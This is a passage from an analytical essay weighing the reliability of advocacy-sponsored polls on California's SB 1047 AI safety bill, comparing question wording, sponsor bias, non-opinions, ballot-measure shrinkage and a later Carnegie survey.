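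The criticism is fair in the looser sense of a poll that leads people to one answer, and it applies to the May poll too. The two polls differ in accuracy. David Binder Research selected favourable facts and described them mildly, while Bold Decision told voters something misleading about which companies the bill covered. The Chamber, though, disclosed much more than David Binder Research did. Its full results include the question, the preceding questions and every answer category, although Lovely reported that it held them back at first and added them later the same day.

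### How much wording can explain

The 15-point gap between the 77% in May and the 62% in September is too large to be chance. Both polls had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. Even if weighting had widened the May margin to six points, the margin for the difference would be only about seven.

The wording may not have caused the gap, because the polls differed in other ways that could have affected the results. In the four months between them, Wiener amended the bill, and Musk and Pelosi took opposite sides on it. AIPI also used online panels in English only, while David Binder Research worked from the voter file and offered interviews in Spanish. The September question added the bill's name, more of its requirements and the opponents' arguments, so even if wording explains the whole gap, nobody can tell from these two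 polls which additions mattered.

YouGov's poll used nearly the same wording as the May poll and found support 16 points higher than in the AIPI–Ball poll. Both YouGov's poll and the AIPI–Ball poll were online and took place in almost the same week, so neither the date nor the use of online interviews can explain the gap, although YouGov's national sample might. For wording to have had little effect, Americans as a whole would have to be much keener on the bill than Californians, and an opposite effect of date or method would have to hide that difference when YouGov's poll is compared with the May poll. This is possible but seems unlikely.

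The polls from early August provide a stronger comparison. AIPI and Bold Decision both interviewed Californians online within nine days of each other, and the bill was not amended in between. AIPI reported 65% support and Bold Decision 28%, a gap of 37 points with a combined margin of error of about six points. The firms defined their samples differently, and AIPI's included voters who might not turn out in November, but this is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from what the voters read, including the promise of 11 million jobs just before the Chamber's question.

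## Objections to polls paid for by advocates, and the replies

After the veto, Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run them. Sponsors can influence a poll by choosing the wording and what to publish. Polls on obscure bills also have other weaknesses, whoever pays for them. People answer questions about things they know little about, and support often shrinks once a campaign begins.

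### The sponsor chooses the wording

People asked about an unfamiliar proposal tend to judge it by whatever comes to mind first, which comes mostly from the question. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how much this matters when people hear from both sides. They asked people about a proposal to manage urban growth after giving each group different arguments to read, some strong, such as preserving open space, and some weak. A strong argument on its own moved opinion towards its side, but strong arguments for and against largely cancelled out. Weak arguments had little effect, and a weak argument presented against a strong one could push people away from the side it supported.

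The May description of SB 1047 was one-sided, so these experiments suggest that it inflated support. They also suggest that adding an opposing argument does not make a question fair if the sponsor picks a weak one. The "fear mongering" line in AIPI's July question may have undersold the opponents' case in this way. The September poll was a better test because Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, helped write it.

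Official wording can make a large difference too. In California, the Field Poll read voters the official ballot language instead of writing its own summaries of propositions. Jarvis (2013), in *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions*, describes Field's two polls on Proposition 21 in 2000. Field first used a short official version, and 30% of voters supported the proposition while 47% opposed it. It then emerged that most voters would see a different version. When Field used that one, 55% supported the proposition and 32% opposed it. Some people may have changed their minds between the two polls, but the 25-point difference in support is larger than the 15-point gap between the May and September polls on SB 1047.

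SB 1047 was never on the ballot, so pollsters had no ballot wording to read out, and either side could object to a summary of the bill. The best reply is that 62% still supported the bill when a critic helped to choose the words. Favourable wording probably explains part of the 77%, but not the majority support on that question. The reply is weaker for the end of the same questionnaire, where fewer than half sided with the bill's supporters.

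### People answer without knowing the subject

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked survey respondents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law he had made up, should be repealed. A third of them gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *How two academics are trying to break the outrage cycle* (2019).

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked different groups different versions of questions about three invented issues to find out why people answered, and then repeated the experiment. They concluded that people answered largely because they felt pressured by how the questions were asked and how interviewers handled "don't know" answers. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, extended this research to a real law, the USA Patriot Act, and warned that pollsters can manufacture opinion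 when they ask about unfamiliar policies.

Interviewers in the May poll told voters what the proposal would do, so voters had something to judge even if they had never heard of SB 1047. This made the poll more informative than a question about an invented act. But voters were reacting to a description they had just heard, which Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, calls hypothetical opinion. At best, it shows what the public would think if everyone learned about the issue in the same words.

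Giving respondents both sides' arguments does not solve this problem. Moore cites a 2010 question on full-body airport scanners that gave the case for and against. Support was 64%, opposition was 32%, and only 4% were unsure, which he thought unrealistic for a policy many people had barely considered. The same criticism applies to AIPI's polls on SB 1047.

Moore also tried to measure how much people cared about their answers. In a poll about New York City's expanding bicycle lanes, he asked supporters how upset they would be if the expansion did not happen, and opponents how upset they were that it was happening. He counted anyone who was not upset as having no real opinion. By that test, a majority of New Yorkers had no opinion, and the rest were about evenly split. Two other polls from around the same time did not ask the follow-up question, and they found overwhelming support, with only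 6% or 7% having no opinion.

The test is strict, since people can sincerely prefer a policy without being upset if they don't get it. Still, it is more demanding than the May poll. Voters could say they "strongly" supported a proposal, as 55% did, without giving anything up, and David Binder Research did not report how they would feel if it failed.

The best reply is that voters can have real views that bear on a bill they have never heard of. Lovely, who was writing a book about the economics and politics of AI, had analysed years of national polls and found that both Republicans and Democrats worried about AI, wanted regulation and did not trust companies to police themselves. Voters can apply those views to a new proposal. But such general views do not settle what the penalties should be or which models the law should cover, and much of the fight over SB 1047 was about those details.

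### The sponsor chooses what to publish

Elections provide the clearest evidence on selective release, because their results show how far off the polls were. According to CNN (2020), the polling site FiveThirtyEight found that internal polls, which campaigns and their allies commission, favored the side that paid by 4 or 5 points more than a nonpartisan poll of the same race would. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* puts the average bias in released presidential polls at about 3 points, and somewhat higher in other races.

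Some misses are far larger. In 2014, a released poll showed Eric Cantor, then the US House majority leader, 34 points ahead in a primary that he lost by 11. Washington Monthly (2026) reported that polls linked to Abdul El-Sayed's campaign forecast a double-digit win in Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, which he won by one point. Several independent polls late in that race had similar results, so the campaign's sponsorship may not explain the whole error.

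Campaigns can create this bias without inventing numbers. They can release a poll from a good week, withhold one from a bad week, or choose the most helpful assumption about who will vote. Pollsters may also want to please their clients. According to Silver Bulletin, a reporter who saw Mitt Romney's internal polls after the 2012 election found that they had favoured him by almost 5 points on average. The campaign had not chosen those polls for publication, so selective release is not the only cause of the bias.

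Taking 5 points off the May result would leave 72% support, but election polls are an imperfect guide to how much to subtract. Election pollsters all ask nearly the same question, and the vote soon exposes their mistakes. An issue pollster has much more freedom over the wording, and there is usually no vote to check the result against. The client can also publish only the most favorable results from a longer survey.

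The profession's rules deal with part of this problem. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers who release a poll to name its sponsor, give the exact wording behind every reported result and explain any weighting. They must also disclose any earlier material in the survey that might have influenced the answers. Within 30 days of a request, they must provide the number of people in each reported subgroup and enough information to calculate response rates.

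The summary of the May poll would not meet the 2026 rules because it omits the client's name, the answer choices and the weighting method. This does not show a breach, since the poll came out two years before those rules. The 2021 version of the code applied at the time, and according to AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, it already called for enough information to allow independent review.

Full compliance with the code would still allow selective release, because the code requires reported findings to be balanced and accurate but does not require researchers to publish every question or poll. Researchers must also correct clients' factual misrepresentations of their data, though the code allows for honest differences of interpretation. The bill's sponsors came close to such a misrepresentation when they counted 77% of voters as part of their coalition.

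AAPOR's voluntary *Transparency Initiative* recognises polling organisations for disclosing their methods, without assessing whether those methods are good. A firm that only conducts the interviews must give its client the required information, but AAPOR accepts that it cannot control what the client publishes.

The usual defence of private polls is that campaigns need accurate numbers to decide how to spend their money. Pollsters who get races wrong can also lose clients, as Cantor's pollster did (Askarinam, 2024, *In defense of internal polling*). Askarinam still advises treating a released poll as the sponsor's best case and asking what voters heard before the main question, which is good advice for the May poll too.

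Another reply is based on polling by the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce had the money and the motive to publish a poll showing that voters opposed SB 1047 when it was described fairly, but the poll it published used a hostile and partly misleading description. This suggests, but does not prove, that opposition was harder to find with neutral wording.

### Support can shrink before it counts

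Support in a poll can differ from support in a vote. Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared the results of about 200 ballot measures with estimates of public opinion in the same states, which they made by combining large surveys with census data. Robinson described the findings to Grossmann (2022) in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*. Polls and votes were clearly related, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7, but large majorities in the polls usually shrank at the ballot box.

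One of the largest falls was in Nevada in 2016, where an estimated 86% of residents supported background checks for all gun sales, but a measure to expand the checks won only 50.4% of the vote. Popular conservative proposals, such as requiring parental consent for abortion, also lost support. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, notes that the study compared all adults with the smaller group who vote. Since adults are somewhat more liberal than voters, this could help explain why liberal measures did worse than expected, but not why conservative ones did.

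Voters may become more cautious when they realise they are changing the law, an effect known as status quo bias. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates*, tested this in 2022 with about 6,000 people and four policies. People saw an ordinary poll question, a version that stressed the change from current law, or the wording of a ballot measure. The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explained some but not all of the gap between issue polls and ballot results, and the effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who changed their position were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

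Jarvis's California figures are closer to the case of SB 1047. He studied 89 propositions in Field Polls from 1998 to 2010. The first poll on each came, on average, four months before the election, which is about the time between the May poll and the veto. Among people with an opinion, support fell by nearly 11 points between the first poll and the vote. Of the 46 propositions that began with more than 50% support, 20 failed.

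An 11-point fall from 77% would leave support for SB 1047 at about two-thirds, and a fall as large as Nevada's would leave it at about 41%. The two-thirds estimate may be too high because large majorities tend to shrink more than small ones and the May description was more one-sided than ballot language. The September poll is a better starting point. Among those who gave an opinion, 71% supported the bill on the first question, and an average fall of 11 points would leave 60%. Some of that fall may already have happened, since those voters had read opposing arguments.

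A campaign may also change opinion in ways that a survey cannot easily reproduce. Washington State voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. A 2019 paper quoted in Jabberwocking's *Surprise! Surveys Are “Unreliable Guides” to Actual Voting Patterns* estimated that support for the second measure was 20 points lower in Washington than in other states, after allowing for ideology and demographics. Washingtonians had experienced a campaign on the issue, which may explain much of the difference.

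Other evidence is more favorable to polls. In The American Prospect, the political scientist Dan Hopkins compared 438 poll questions about upcoming ballot measures with the results. The average error was 7.8 points, but on most issues the polls did not lean strongly in either direction. Hopkins studied polls about specific measures, whereas Robinson and his colleagues used broader questions about policy. The May poll is more like the broader kind, since it did not name the bill and voters had no decision to make.

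Even when polls overstate support for a measure, a majority may still favor it. The Hill pointed out that background-check measures won in three of the four states where they had done much worse than polls suggested. Robinson himself thought the fairest estimate of opinion probably lay between the polls and the vote.

A governor deciding whether to sign a bill also has to consider whether voters would punish the wrong choice. In the May poll, 86% of respondents considered AI safety regulation important. But the published result did not rank it against housing, crime or the cost of living, and it is easy to call an issue important without having to compare it with others.

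Campaign groups still commission such polls, and some now ask about voting. In May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% of 866 likely voters in one California congressional district opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, but only 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening them. The group then released a similar poll from Massachusetts, in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), to oppose a federal bill that would override state AI laws.

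### Lovely's reply and the Carnegie survey

Lovely answered the charge of bias by citing the September poll and his reading of years of national polling. In the September poll, a majority still supported the bill even though an opponent had helped to test the arguments against it. This is a good reply to the claim that sponsors created the majority through slanted wording, but it does not show how strongly voters cared or whether their support would have lasted through a long campaign.

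One check on these polls is a later survey by an organisation that had not campaigned for or against SB 1047. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), YouGov interviewed 1,601 California adults in English and Spanish in June and July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. The Carnegie team took advice from government, industry and civil society but made the final decisions about the questions. Carnegie had some involvement in the policy debate, because some of its scholars had contributed to a state-commissioned report on frontier AI.

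In the survey, 77% agreed that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm, requirements similar to those in SB 1047. That included 57% who strongly agreed, close to the 55% who strongly supported the proposal in May 2024.

The identical 77% is partly a coincidence, because the surveys differed. A year after the May poll, Carnegie interviewed adults instead of likely voters and asked about "the government" without specifying California. Its published summary of the question does not mention lawsuits, biological weapons or any argument against testing. The Carnegie result makes it less likely that sponsorship produced the high support in May, but it does not show how people would respond to arguments against the bill.

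Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, which could have inflated Carnegie's figure. But only 45% of respondents supported a public computing cluster for AI research, one of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, and more Republicans opposed it than supported it. Many respondents also said they had no view on other subjects, including 36% who did not know whether emerging technologies would help to produce good policy.

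Two-thirds of Californians also said AI was important to the state's economic growth and competitiveness, which opponents of SB 1047 had stressed. Fifty-three percent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, including 60% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans. Carnegie did not ask how many jobs or how much investment people would give up for safety, the trade-off that a campaign against a bill like SB 1047 would focus on.

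The survey lends less support to the argument supporters used most. Only 38% of Californians listed AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72% for privacy and 61% for cybersecurity. Klaus and colleagues could not tell whether people had weighed the weapons risk and found it less serious or knew less about it. Loss of human control over AI worried 56%, so the May description may have left out a danger that more voters feared than biological weapons.
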